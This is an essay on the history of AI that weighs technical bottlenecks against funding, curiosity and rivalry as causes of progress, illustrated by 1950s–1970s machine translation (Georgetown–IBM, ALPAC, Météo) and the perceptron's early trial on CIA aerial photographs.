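# What drove the history of AI: technical problem-solving, or funding, curiosity and competition

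## The rival explanations and how to test them

Since about 1950, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as translating a text, recognising a face or playing chess. They have gone from programs that handled a few chosen sentences or a game of draughts to systems that converse, interpret pictures and write software. Why AI advanced, and why it advanced faster at some times than at others, is open to dispute. One explanation is that people gathered data faster than anyone could process it, engineers built machines to cope, and each solution exposed the next technical problem. The other is that governments and companies paid for the work, researchers were curious and rivals feared falling behind.

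Most inventions fit both explanations, which makes the dispute hard to settle. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) describes a simple example from outside AI, the gyrocompass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and the magnetism of both disturbed ships' compasses. Guns also fired farther, so a small error in the compass reading led to a large miss. Several inventors, including the American Elmer Sperry, worked on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War they had introduced a compass that relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism. This fits the technical explanation, but an intensifying arms race funded the research, so a historian could as fairly describe the episode as navies paying for an advantage. Both descriptions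 are true, but we can't tell from either whether the gyrocompass would have been invented in peacetime, or how much later.

### Neural networks, training, compute and benchmarks

Much of the history of AI concerns the *neural network*, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Any rule the network has for recognising a cat lies in these connection strengths, not in instructions that someone wrote down.

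*Training* uses examples to set those strengths. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. Training a good network can take millions of examples or more, and for many tasks a person has to supply the right answer to each.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP). A laboratory can get more of it by using faster chips, using more chips or running them for longer. Growth in compute therefore fits both explanations, because faster chips are a technical advance and buying more chips takes more funding.

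A *benchmark* is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed score, on which researchers compare rival systems. A typical one is a set of correctly labelled photographs that are not used in training, and the score is the percentage that a system labels correctly. Benchmarks fit both explanations, because engineers can use a low score to find which part of a system is weak, and a public ranking gives them a reason to compete.

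### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

The phrase "data-processing bottleneck" can mean two different things. A *data backlog* exists when people have more documents, images or recordings than they can process, as when an intelligence agency collects more foreign newspapers than its translators can read. The demand comes from outside AI research, and more translators might satisfy the agency as well as a translation program would. A *technical bottleneck* is the one component, whether data, computing power or method, that holds back a whole system. If a translation program has an excellent dictionary but runs on a computer too slow to search it, the computer is the bottleneck, and perhaps only the programmers know about it.

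Researchers who train neural networks often have too little data, and a backlog of unprocessed material doesn't necessarily give them what they need. A warehouse of unread Russian journals, for example, can't be used to train a translation program in the way described above until somebody has translated a good part of it. A backlog does show that somebody had a reason to want the result, and perhaps to pay for it. This makes it awkward evidence for the technical explanation, because a backlog that somebody will pay to clear is also evidence of demand.

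### The technical explanation

In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1969) argued that the desire to cut costs cannot explain why engineers worked on one problem in one decade and another in the next, because firms always want to cut costs. He accepted that the ultimate incentives are economic, but attributed much of the sequence and timing of inventions to imbalances between the parts of a system. A part that lags behind the others wastes their improvement, and the people who work with the system every day can see it. Rosenberg called anything that concentrates attention in this way a *focusing device*.

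His best example is high-speed steel, where one improvement made the next problem obvious and solving that problem opened up further work. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools of a new alloy that worked hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, where the earlier maximum for heavy cuts had been 18 to 22. Existing lathes could not run fast enough or stand the strain, so their makers redesigned the frames, drives and controls. They went further than the new steel required, replacing cone pulleys with gear levers, and the heavier, more rigid machines could be used in ways the old ones could not.

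Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, made the bolder claim that production technology advances in a roughly fixed order. Building a steam engine, for example, takes knowledge of steam, the ability to make large iron cylinders accurately, and other industries that can adapt their products to fit. On this view, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed because he designed it before the supporting industry existed. Heilbroner also saw multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time, as a sign that the order is not accidental. But he admitted that it is easy to slide from "after" to "because of" when reasoning about technical sequences. The risk is especially high with AI, because anyone who knows what came later can arrange the earlier steps as a chain of problems and solutions. Rosenberg was just as modest about his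 own cases, remarking that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing".

Rosenberg's focusing devices include strikes, wars and laws as well as technical problems like those in the high-speed steel case. Richard Roberts invented the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, in 1825 after Manchester cotton manufacturers asked him for help against striking spinners. Sweden's law against stream pollution pushed pulp makers to find a use for their waste liquor. Rosenberg's argument supports the claim that a specific, visible problem steers inventors better than a general wish for profit, but not the claim that the problem must come from the technology itself.

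Hughes called the lagging component a *reverse salient*, a military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) traces the growth of electric power from 1880 to 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on the book, describes how generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each presented such an obstacle. Many inventors worked on these obstacles independently and often solved them at the same time.

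Hughes added the idea of *technological momentum*, the tendency of a large technology to keep advancing and to resist replacement once it is widely used. This idea only partly supports a technical explanation of AI. Momentum comes partly from engineers' skills and the factories that make specialised parts, but also from the fortunes of banks and investors, government agencies, professional societies and schools. A field could still have momentum after its original technical problem had gone, because so many people's careers and savings depended on it.

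Hughes also didn't think that technical factors alone determine how a technology develops. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated electricity system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. Hughes traced the difference to laws Parliament had passed from 1882, which kept electricity supply within local authority boundaries, some of them medieval. He found nothing wrong with British physics and engineering courses, or with the equipment.

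The sociologist James Beniger made the argument about overload in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He argued that steam power sped up American industry and transport until people could no longer keep track of them. Trains collided, and railways lost freight cars for months at a time. Between the 1840s and the 1920s, inventors responded with most of the important information-processing and communication technologies still in use when he wrote, and he saw the computer as a later part of the same response. If he is right, AI comes from a long line of machines and offices that people set up because they had more information than they could handle.

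The argument explains why an overloaded organisation might welcome a machine that reads, but it leaves open why anyone built one. Organisations have other ways of dealing with overload. Beniger himself gave a large role to bureaucracy and to rationalisation, which he defined as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". For example, a clerk using a standard form with twelve boxes ignores whatever does not fit in them. An agency with a backlog can print such forms, read a sample, hire staff or let the pile grow.

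### Money, curiosity and rivalry

The opposing view, which economists call *demand pull*, is that people make inventions mainly because someone is ready to pay for them. Its best-known evidence comes from the economist Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Schmookler assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible. On his account, inventors turn to large markets because success pays more there and because more people come across the problem. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) recounts how he counted patents on capital goods, meaning the equipment and processes that industries use in production, and assigned each patent to the industry that would use it. Across as many as 23 industries, in periods between 1936 and 1950, the amount an industry invested accounted statistically for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and industries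 that invested twice as much had roughly twice as many patents.

Scherer repeated the exercise on a larger scale. His team read 15,112 patents issued to 443 large American corporations in 1976 and 1977 and sorted those with specific uses among 245 manufacturing industries. The link survived in a weaker form. Investment now accounted for 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods patents, while purchases of materials accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in patents on industrial materials. Among industries with at least one capital-goods patent, the fitted line was

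log P = −0.1 + 0.686 log I,

where P is the number of patents and I is investment in millions of dollars. Since 2 to the power 0.686 is about 1.61, an industry with twice the investment had about 61 percent more patents. More money went with more invention, at a diminishing rate.

Scherer then sorted the patents by the industry that produced them and found that technology also mattered. Sales alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation in patents. When he divided the industries into seven groups by the richness of their technical knowledge, and let the number of patents per dollar of sales differ between groups, the figure rose to 81 percent. In the fitted equation, an additional $100 million of sales was associated with about 9.5 more patents in electronics, compared with 1.2 in industries with mainly mechanical technology.

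Some of that gap may reflect how readily different industries file patents, although Scherer got very similar results when he replaced patents with spending on research and development. The study is also weak evidence that demand came first, because patents tracked investment in 1974 most closely, about when the inventors were doing the work. Scherer acknowledged that this could be chance, or that firms could have anticipated the demand. He concluded that an adequate account needs both demand and technical opportunity, and the figures support this.

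Mowery and Rosenberg's 1979 paper *The influence of market demand upon innovation* reviewed studies that had found demand "calling forth" innovations in firms. According to a summary on the academic wiki AcaWiki, they objected that researchers had defined demand too broadly, left basic research out of their samples, and studied the spread of inventions when they meant to explain their origin. They concluded that demand was necessary but not sufficient. The objection about definitions matters most for AI. People have wanted machine translation, in some sense, for as long as they have spoken different languages. If every such wish counts as demand, then demand was always there and cannot explain why good translation programs arrived when they did. A useful demand-pull explanation has to specify who was buying, when, and for how much.

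Buyers are only part of this explanation. Hughes cites the historian Edwin Layton's distinction between scientists, who seek to know, and technologists, who seek to design means to society's ends. AI has always had both. Someone who writes a chess program to find out what thinking is doesn't need a customer for it, but does need access to a computer. Scientists also compete for credit, which goes largely to whoever publishes a discovery first, so they may hurry to solve a problem that no company or ministry cares about.

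A community's *research culture*, meaning what it rewards, finds interesting and counts as progress, can steer a technology even when the customer is the same. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the laboratory of Charles Stark Draper, which designed guidance systems for American missiles. Draper's team pursued the greatest possible accuracy partly because they were good at that problem. Other laboratories, working with government agencies on the same kind of weapon, put reliability and cost first.

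Rivalry between states or companies is harder to assign to one explanation or the other, as Rosenberg's history of warships shows. In the 1850s better guns led navies to put armour on their ships, thicker armour led to bigger guns, and within thirty or forty years the modern warship had emerged. Fear of the enemy kept the money coming, but the latest gun or armour determined what the engineers did with it.

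### Joining the two, and three meanings of "cause"

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi tried to combine the two views. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his paper, he objected that demand pull reduces technical progress to a choice among existing technologies, and that technology push, the opposite view, leaves out economic activity. Dosi proposed that engineers work within a *technological paradigm*, a cluster of possible solutions to a problem and the knowledge, skill and experience they require. Economic and institutional forces help select the paradigm, and engineers then improve the technology along the path it sets, which Dosi called a trajectory.

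In Dosi's scheme, choosing between writing rules by hand and training a neural network would be a choice of paradigm, while making a network larger or its training faster would be movement along a trajectory. Money and research culture could then have decided which approach won, and technical bottlenecks the order of the steps within it. This account may be correct, but it is flexible enough to fit almost any history after the fact. Dosi offered no model that could predict which paradigm would win, and he conceded that his analogy with scientific paradigms might be tenuous. Studies of firms did not settle the question either. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) described the research on push and pull as inconclusive.

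People who argue about what "drove" an invention mean different things by the word. Sometimes they mean a *necessary condition*, without which the invention could not have come. James Watt's steam engine became commercially practical only when he could use John Wilkinson's boring mill to make accurate cylinders, though the mill doesn't explain why anyone wanted the engine. Sometimes they mean a *trigger*, an event that explains why something happened when it did. Japan's occupation of southeast Asia in the Second World War cut off natural rubber, which led the United States to build a synthetic rubber industry. Sometimes they mean a *cause of speed or direction*. Arms-race money plausibly sped up the development of the gyrocompass, and Parliament's laws made London's electricity supply develop differently from Chicago's.

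Much of the disagreement over what drove AI comes from confusing these meanings. Training a neural network requires a computer that somebody has paid for, so money is always a necessary condition. But money may not explain why one method overtook another in a particular year. Likewise, a technical component can be indispensable and still go unused for a decade because nobody with a budget is interested.

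### Four tests

Four questions can separate the explanations in a particular case, provided that the evidence comes from the time and not from later recollection.

| Question | Expected if technical problems drove progress | Expected if money, curiosity or rivalry drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a documented backlog, and did those who had it pay for or use the result? | Records describe the backlog before the research starts, and the people who have it adopt the machine | Researchers or sponsors have other aims; the backlog is absent, or appears mainly in requests for money |
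| Did progress follow soon after a missing component arrived? | Results improve within a few years, even where budgets are flat | The component lies idle until a sponsor, a contest or a fashion takes it up |
| What happened when money changed and technique did not? | Work stays stuck at the same obstacle, however much anyone spends | Progress slows when money goes and recovers when it returns |
| Did people with other motives reach the same result? | Yes, because all of them faced the same obstacle | Seldom; different aims lead to different machines, or only the well-funded group succeeds |

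The backlog question can weaken the technical explanation more than it can support it. If the people with the backlog neither paid for the machine nor used it, the backlog probably did not cause it. If they did pay, the case also fits demand pull, and the choice between the two explanations has to rest on the other questions. Use is stronger evidence than payment, because an agency may fund research out of general interest or because a rival is doing so, but it is unlikely to use a machine for its daily work if the machine does not help.

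It is hard to decide which component was missing, because anyone looking back from a success can call the last thing to arrive the obstacle. The claim is much stronger when researchers named the component beforehand, or when an old method, otherwise unchanged, began to work once they had it. It also matters who made the component and why. A chip that was designed for another market and borrowed by AI researchers is technical good luck, while one that a government commissioned for AI is an effect of funding, even if progress follows within the year.

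A change in funding with no change in technique comes closest to an experiment, but clean cases are rare. Sponsors often withdraw because they think a method has stalled, in which case the technical failure caused the cut. Research also takes years, so work funded before a cut may still produce results after it. The most informative cases are those in which funding changed for an outside reason, such as a war, an election or a change in the law, or in which one country cut its funding and another, with the same methods, did not.

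Testing the role of other motives requires comparing groups that really differed. Several inventors produced a gyrocompass at about the same time, but the same arms race drove the market for all of them, so their agreement is little evidence that the technical problem would have been enough. The technical explanation would be much stronger if a merchant shipping line or a physicist with no naval money had arrived at the same instrument. Disagreement can also be informative. When the Manhattan Project had to choose a coolant for its plutonium reactors, DuPont's engineers favoured gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water, which the project eventually adopted. They all faced the same cooling problem, but their training and experience led them to different answers, which a purely technical account would have trouble explaining.

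## Machine translation and the backlog of Russian papers, 1949–1977

Machine translation looks like the clearest early case in the history of AI of a data backlog leading to a new technology. After the Second World War, American officials worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities, and many American scientists could not read Russian. Over about a decade, US government agencies spent millions of dollars trying to get computers to translate Soviet papers. But the man whose proposal started the research gave other reasons for it.

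### Weaver's memorandum

Warren Weaver was a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that funds research. In July 1949 he sent some 30 acquaintances a memorandum on using computers to translate. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, calls it probably the most influential publication of the field's early days in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999).

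Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, began with the harm that the multitude of languages did to international understanding. He quoted a letter he had written in 1947 to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described how the amount of translation needed appalled people at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's backlog did not consist of Soviet research. Weaver also had a technical reason. He knew what wartime computers could do, and he had guessed that new codebreaking methods worked even when the codebreaker did not know the message's language. He suggested treating a Russian article as English written in an unfamiliar code. Others were simply curious. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949) asked why machines that could calculate and play chess should not also translate.

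Weaver knew that a word-for-word dictionary would fail because many words have several meanings. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees only that word can't tell which. If the reader also sees enough words on either side, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver wanted statistical studies to find the smallest number of surrounding words that would usually work. He expected it to be close to zero in mathematics, where a word seldom has more than one meaning, so he thought technical writing would be the easiest place to start. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical scheme to be very promising. Researchers did not seriously pursue statistical translation until about four decades later, and in the meantime most of them wrote rules by hand.

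### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

At the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in 1952, a Department of Defense official said his department would probably provide money. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had been General Eisenhower's interpreter and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, arrived a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. IBM, whose head was a friend of his, agreed to collaborate. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins reconstructs the system they built and concludes that Dostert probably cared more about attracting research funds than about the experiment itself.

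On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, each for a whole word, a stem or an ending. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code selected the rule to apply, and the others were labels that the rules for neighbouring entries could check. One rule copied out a word's first translation, and another could reverse two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". The other four chose between two translations by checking the codes of the word before or after, and one of them could also change the word order.

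The sentence *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, in the team's own spelling of Russian, went through the program like this:

| Russian entry | English choices | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | The next entry, *-a*, has code 222, which selects the second choice | angle |
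| -a | of / (nothing) | The entry before lacks code 23, so take the first choice and put it in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | The next word has code 25, which selects the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by / (nothing) | No code 23 before it | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / (nothing) | No code 23 before the ending | of length |
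| dug-, -yi | arc; of / (nothing) | No code 23 before the ending | of arc |
| k | to / for | The next entry has code 221, which selects the first choice | to |
| radyius-, -u | radius; to / (nothing) | *k* has code 23, so drop the ending's "to" | radius |

The output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The program chose "angle" rather than "coal" by spelling, because the Russian words take different endings here, *ugla* and *uglya*. Newspapers emphasized this choice, which looked as if the machine had understood the context.

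The program could not do much with other sentences. A rule could usually check only the neighbouring word, and no Russian word could have more than two translations. An ending such as *-a* produced either "of" or nothing, although Russian endings correspond to several English prepositions. The samples included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The program did not identify nouns and verbs. For example, the verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using the codes on the preceding word. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears" because, in the only sample sentence that used this verb with his name, he appears for work late in the morning. If someone had typed the Russian for "Vladimir is the director", which uses the same verb, the machine would have printed "appears" again. New sentences would have needed new codes, and codes that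 worked for one sentence could cause errors in another.

Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight, but he predicted that computers might translate several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three. He thought about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and nearly $1.5 million later. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned the method and started again.

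News of the demonstration also reached Moscow. Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM's headquarters in early 1954, and his survey of the field that October led the KGB to support research. By 1956 his colleagues had a small program that translated English into Russian, again by checking neighbouring words. The similarity is poor evidence that the technical problem alone would have led everyone to the same approach, because the Soviet group knew about the American program and had a similar reason to want its rival's papers.

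### Was there a shortage of translators?

In October 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had been paying for machine translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them on it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee accepted two grounds for funding such work. The work could be challenging research broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. Because most of the money had been for practical ends, the committee examined translation as a whole, including translation by people.

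ALPAC found a surplus of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government agency that sent work to specialists at home, had 4,000 under contract, used about 300 in an average month, and could have doubled its output immediately. Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to all of them and received 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people.

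ALPAC considered it decisive that no intelligence organisation it had met was asking for more money for human translation, while several agencies wanted more for machine translation. It also heard that analysts had no time to read additional translations. If so, even a perfect translating machine would only have produced translations that analysts had no time to read. This is good evidence that agencies were using a supposed backlog to justify research money. They may have been sincere, since a machine might eventually have been cheaper than people, but they were not behaving as if they had an urgent shortage.

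The evidence has two weaknesses. ALPAC measured jobs and budgets, not unread documents, and it admitted that the needs of intelligence agencies were harder to judge. It also did its study a decade after the New York demonstration. JPRS opened only in 1957, and its output grew from 38,000 pages in its first 16 months to 273,449 in fiscal year 1964. There may well have been a real backlog in the early 1950s that hired translators cleared while machine translation was still failing.

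### Cost and quality

ALPAC then asked whether the machines were at least cheaper or better. The US Air Force had been running a translation system at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio since February 1964. Forty-three people worked there, many of them *posteditors*, who corrected the computer's English. Its translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overheads, and took 109 days on average. JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60 and promised 50 pages in 15 days. For an imaginary agency that needed 11 million Russian words a year, ALPAC made these rough estimates:

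| Method | Quality | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| JPRS | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output, corrected by posteditors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | More than $80,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Uncorrected output was by far the cheapest to produce, but people took about twice as long to read it. ALPAC put this into an equation for the saving S on each 1,000 words:

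S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours that each version takes to read. With ALPAC's figures of $21.60, $7.63, $10, 0.16 hours and 0.08 hours, S is 13.97 − 0.80N dollars. The machine therefore saved money with up to 17 readers and lost it with 18 or more. One agency sent out 175 copies of most of its translations, which on this reckoning made the machine a very expensive choice. But a copy sent is not necessarily a copy read, and ALPAC itself complained of translations that nobody read.

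The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, compared the quality of three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences for intelligibility from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that the general idea was clear only after considerable study. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Eighteen readers of Russian ranked the human and machine translations much as the undergraduates had. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so the programs could translate certain sentences well, but not reliably.

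ALPAC also printed four recent systems' translations of an article on space biology. In the Air Force's version, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Weaver's problem of multiple meanings remained unsolved. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, still believed that automatic translation would come, but he wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier". He said that a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and that nobody yet had the basic knowledge this required. ALPAC concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing, and that none was likely to do so soon.

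Yngve's testimony is strong evidence for a technical bottleneck, because he identified the missing component decades before anyone supplied it. The sponsors had provided about ten years of funding and believed they needed translations, but neither the money nor the perceived need produced a method for choosing the right meaning in ordinary text.

### The fall in funding, and objections to ALPAC

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's findings ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the NSF did not return to the subject until 1985. The journal *Mechanical Translation*, which Yngve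 had helped to found in the months after the New York demonstration, also closed, although it still had 1,092 subscribers. Yngve (1970) recalled the enthusiasm of the late 1950s with nostalgia.

Some of the decline came before ALPAC published its report. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funds after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. The Air Force's support fell from about $2 million in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Other projects outlasted the committee, with Wayne State University's continuing until 1972 and Texas's until 1975. Sponsors withdrew largely because the technique had stalled, and the worst of the stall came while they were still funding the work, so the episode doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of losing funding from the effect of technical problems.

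Hutchins objects that the committee judged the research only by the American government's short-term need to read Russian, and ignored businesses and other languages. He also thinks it was unfair of ALPAC to compare output from the four recent systems with sentences from 1954 and remark that the older ones read better. The 1954 program was a demonstration using chosen sentences, while the later systems attempted any text, and two of them were still prototypes. ALPAC's figure of $20 million for government spending included conferences, loosely related linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Hutchins puts spending on American research nearer $12–13 million. He still accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

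ALPAC wanted some of the research to continue. It credited machine translation with valuable results for linguistics. When researchers programmed computers to analyse the grammar of ordinary sentences, the programs produced many more possible structures than linguists had expected, and linguists had to revise their ideas about syntax. The committee wanted linguistics supported as a science, whether or not it helped translators. The academy feared that readers would take the findings as a reason to cut this work too, so it asked Pierce for a separate statement. He recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. He wanted large projects because small models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

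### Météo and the weather bulletins

ALPAC had also praised the use of computers for a smaller part of the job. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in order of appearance. Translators took 66 percent longer on average without the glossary, and made a third fewer errors with it. The tests involved only a few translators, but they suggested that a limited technique could be useful for a narrow task.

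Canada's Météo system, developed at the University of Montreal, applied the same principle to complete translations. From about 1977 it translated English weather bulletins into French. The government had to issue bulletins in both languages, new ones arrived every day, and a late forecast was useless, so the backlog was real and the people responsible for it used the system. The bulletins also repeated a small vocabulary in short, standard phrases, which removed most of the ambiguity that had made the Russian systems fail. Hutchins gives weather reports as an example of the highly restricted subjects in which machine translation can be used without human editing. Météo's rules would have been no use for a paper on space biology, but the weather service, unlike the sponsors of the Russian programs, needed to translate only one kind of text. Good translation of unrestricted text came only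 with neural networks in the 2010s.

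## Reading aerial photographs, postcodes and cheques, 1957–2017

The CIA's photo-interpreters, who searched pictures from spy planes for missiles and airfields, had a much better documented backlog than the agencies that paid for machine translation, which could have hired more translators. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified documents to describe how the interpreters worked around the clock whenever a U-2 brought back film of the Soviet Union. Their director, Arthur Lundahl, estimated that they worked 200,000 hours of overtime in one building, although his staff had grown from about 60 to about 225 by 1958. In August 1960 the first successful American photographic satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the previous U-2 flights combined. Less than two months later, Lundahl asked for machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and eventually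 find particular shapes. He started the work with money from his own budget.

Here the people with the backlog described it first and then paid for research, as the technical explanation predicts. But a psychologist trying to explain the brain had already invented the best-known machine they went on to test.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wrote in the laboratory's magazine that his project grew out of a search for the physical basis of experience and intelligence (Rosenblatt, 1958). The project had been running for over a year when the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, began to support it in July 1957. Rosenblatt thought his machine, the *perceptron*, might one day read handwriting, translate speech or land aircraft, but he expected no practical uses soon. His article did not mention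 sorting aerial photographs. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented the idea to psychologists as a theory of memory, in which a brain stores what it learns as connections and keeps no copies of what it has seen.

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine that his team built. A camera held a grid of 20 by 20 photocells, each either on or off. Wires connected the photocells, more or less at random, to 512 *association units*, which each switched on when their inputs added up to more than a set threshold. The association units sent signals to up to eight *response units*. A small motor turned a dial on each association unit to set the strength of its signal, and the positions of these dials were the machine's entire memory. A response unit added up the signals from the active association units and output 1 if the total was above a threshold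 near zero, and 0 otherwise.

To train the machine, an operator showed it a pattern and corrected only wrong answers. If the answer was 0 and should have been 1, the motors raised the strength of every active unit. If it was 1 and should have been 0, they lowered it. In a simplified form with steps of fixed size, the rule is

new vᵢ = old vᵢ + (t − y) × aᵢ,

where vᵢ is the strength of unit i, aᵢ is 1 if that unit is active and 0 if not, t is the correct answer and y is the machine's answer.

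Suppose three association units, A, B and C, all start at 0. The letter X activates A and B, the letter O activates B and C, and the operator wants an output of 1 for X and 0 for O.

| Step | Pattern | Total from active units | Answer | Correct answer | A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | O | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | X | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
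| 4 | O | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |

Two corrections are enough. Unit B ends at zero because it responds to both letters, so it can't help tell them apart. An X in a slightly different place would activate many of the same units as the first one, so the machine would probably get it right without further training. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 92 percent of those shapes and 85 percent of new ones.

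Training changed only the dials and not the random wiring between the photocells and the association units, so the machine could not learn which features of an image were worth detecting.

### Researchers without a backlog

Others had tried to make machines learn before Rosenblatt, also for largely intellectual reasons. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, studied a small group who worked on the problem between 1950 and 1953. One of them, the British physicist Donald MacKay, had imagined in a 1949 report an "artefact" that would gather facts, draw fresh conclusions and surprise the people who talked to it. He suggested that a little random noise might give it bright ideas, but that too much would resemble insanity. He hoped thinking about such a device would help explain knowledge itself. Warren Weaver, who had proposed machine translation,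 gave him a Rockefeller scholarship, which MacKay used in 1951 to visit more than 120 American laboratories.

Oliver Selfridge, who popularised similar ideas in the mid-1950s, asked how a program could treat many different handwritten As as the same letter, yet read the same mark as the letter O in one place and a zero in another. He was especially excited that such programs might suggest new scientific hypotheses. A post office would first have asked what percentage of items a program labelled correctly, but Mendon-Plasek found that researchers in this field seldom justified their programs that way, because their data and methods varied too much for fair comparison.

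Military demand had some influence. MacKay had spent the war automating gunfire for the British Admiralty, and this work led him to wonder which human activities nobody could mechanise. But he and Selfridge were not trying to clear a backlog of documents or photographs, and they took up the problem of learning to recognise patterns several years before Lundahl wrote his memorandum.

### The CIA tries the perceptron

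The Navy also paid for the first attempt to apply the perceptron to aerial photographs. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, wrote that the Mark I was "not designed for specific tasks such as photo interpretation". He hoped that later machines could search large quantities of mostly uninteresting film for one kind of object. His team trained the Mark I to respond to a target and ignore everything else:

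| Target | Other patterns shown | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 100% | 59% |
| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 100% | 17% |
| Ship against lines or dots | Lines or dots alone | 83% | 12% |
| Aircraft in a protective bay | Empty bay, aircraft alone, other airfield structures | 92% | 6% |

The ship and aircraft results look promising, but the team showed each pattern only 12 times, always upright. More importantly, the team made the patterns by tracing objects from photographs and filling in the outlines, because 400 photocells that registered only black or white turned a real aerial photograph into a jumble of spots. A person had therefore already done the hardest part of the job, finding the ship and separating it from the sea.

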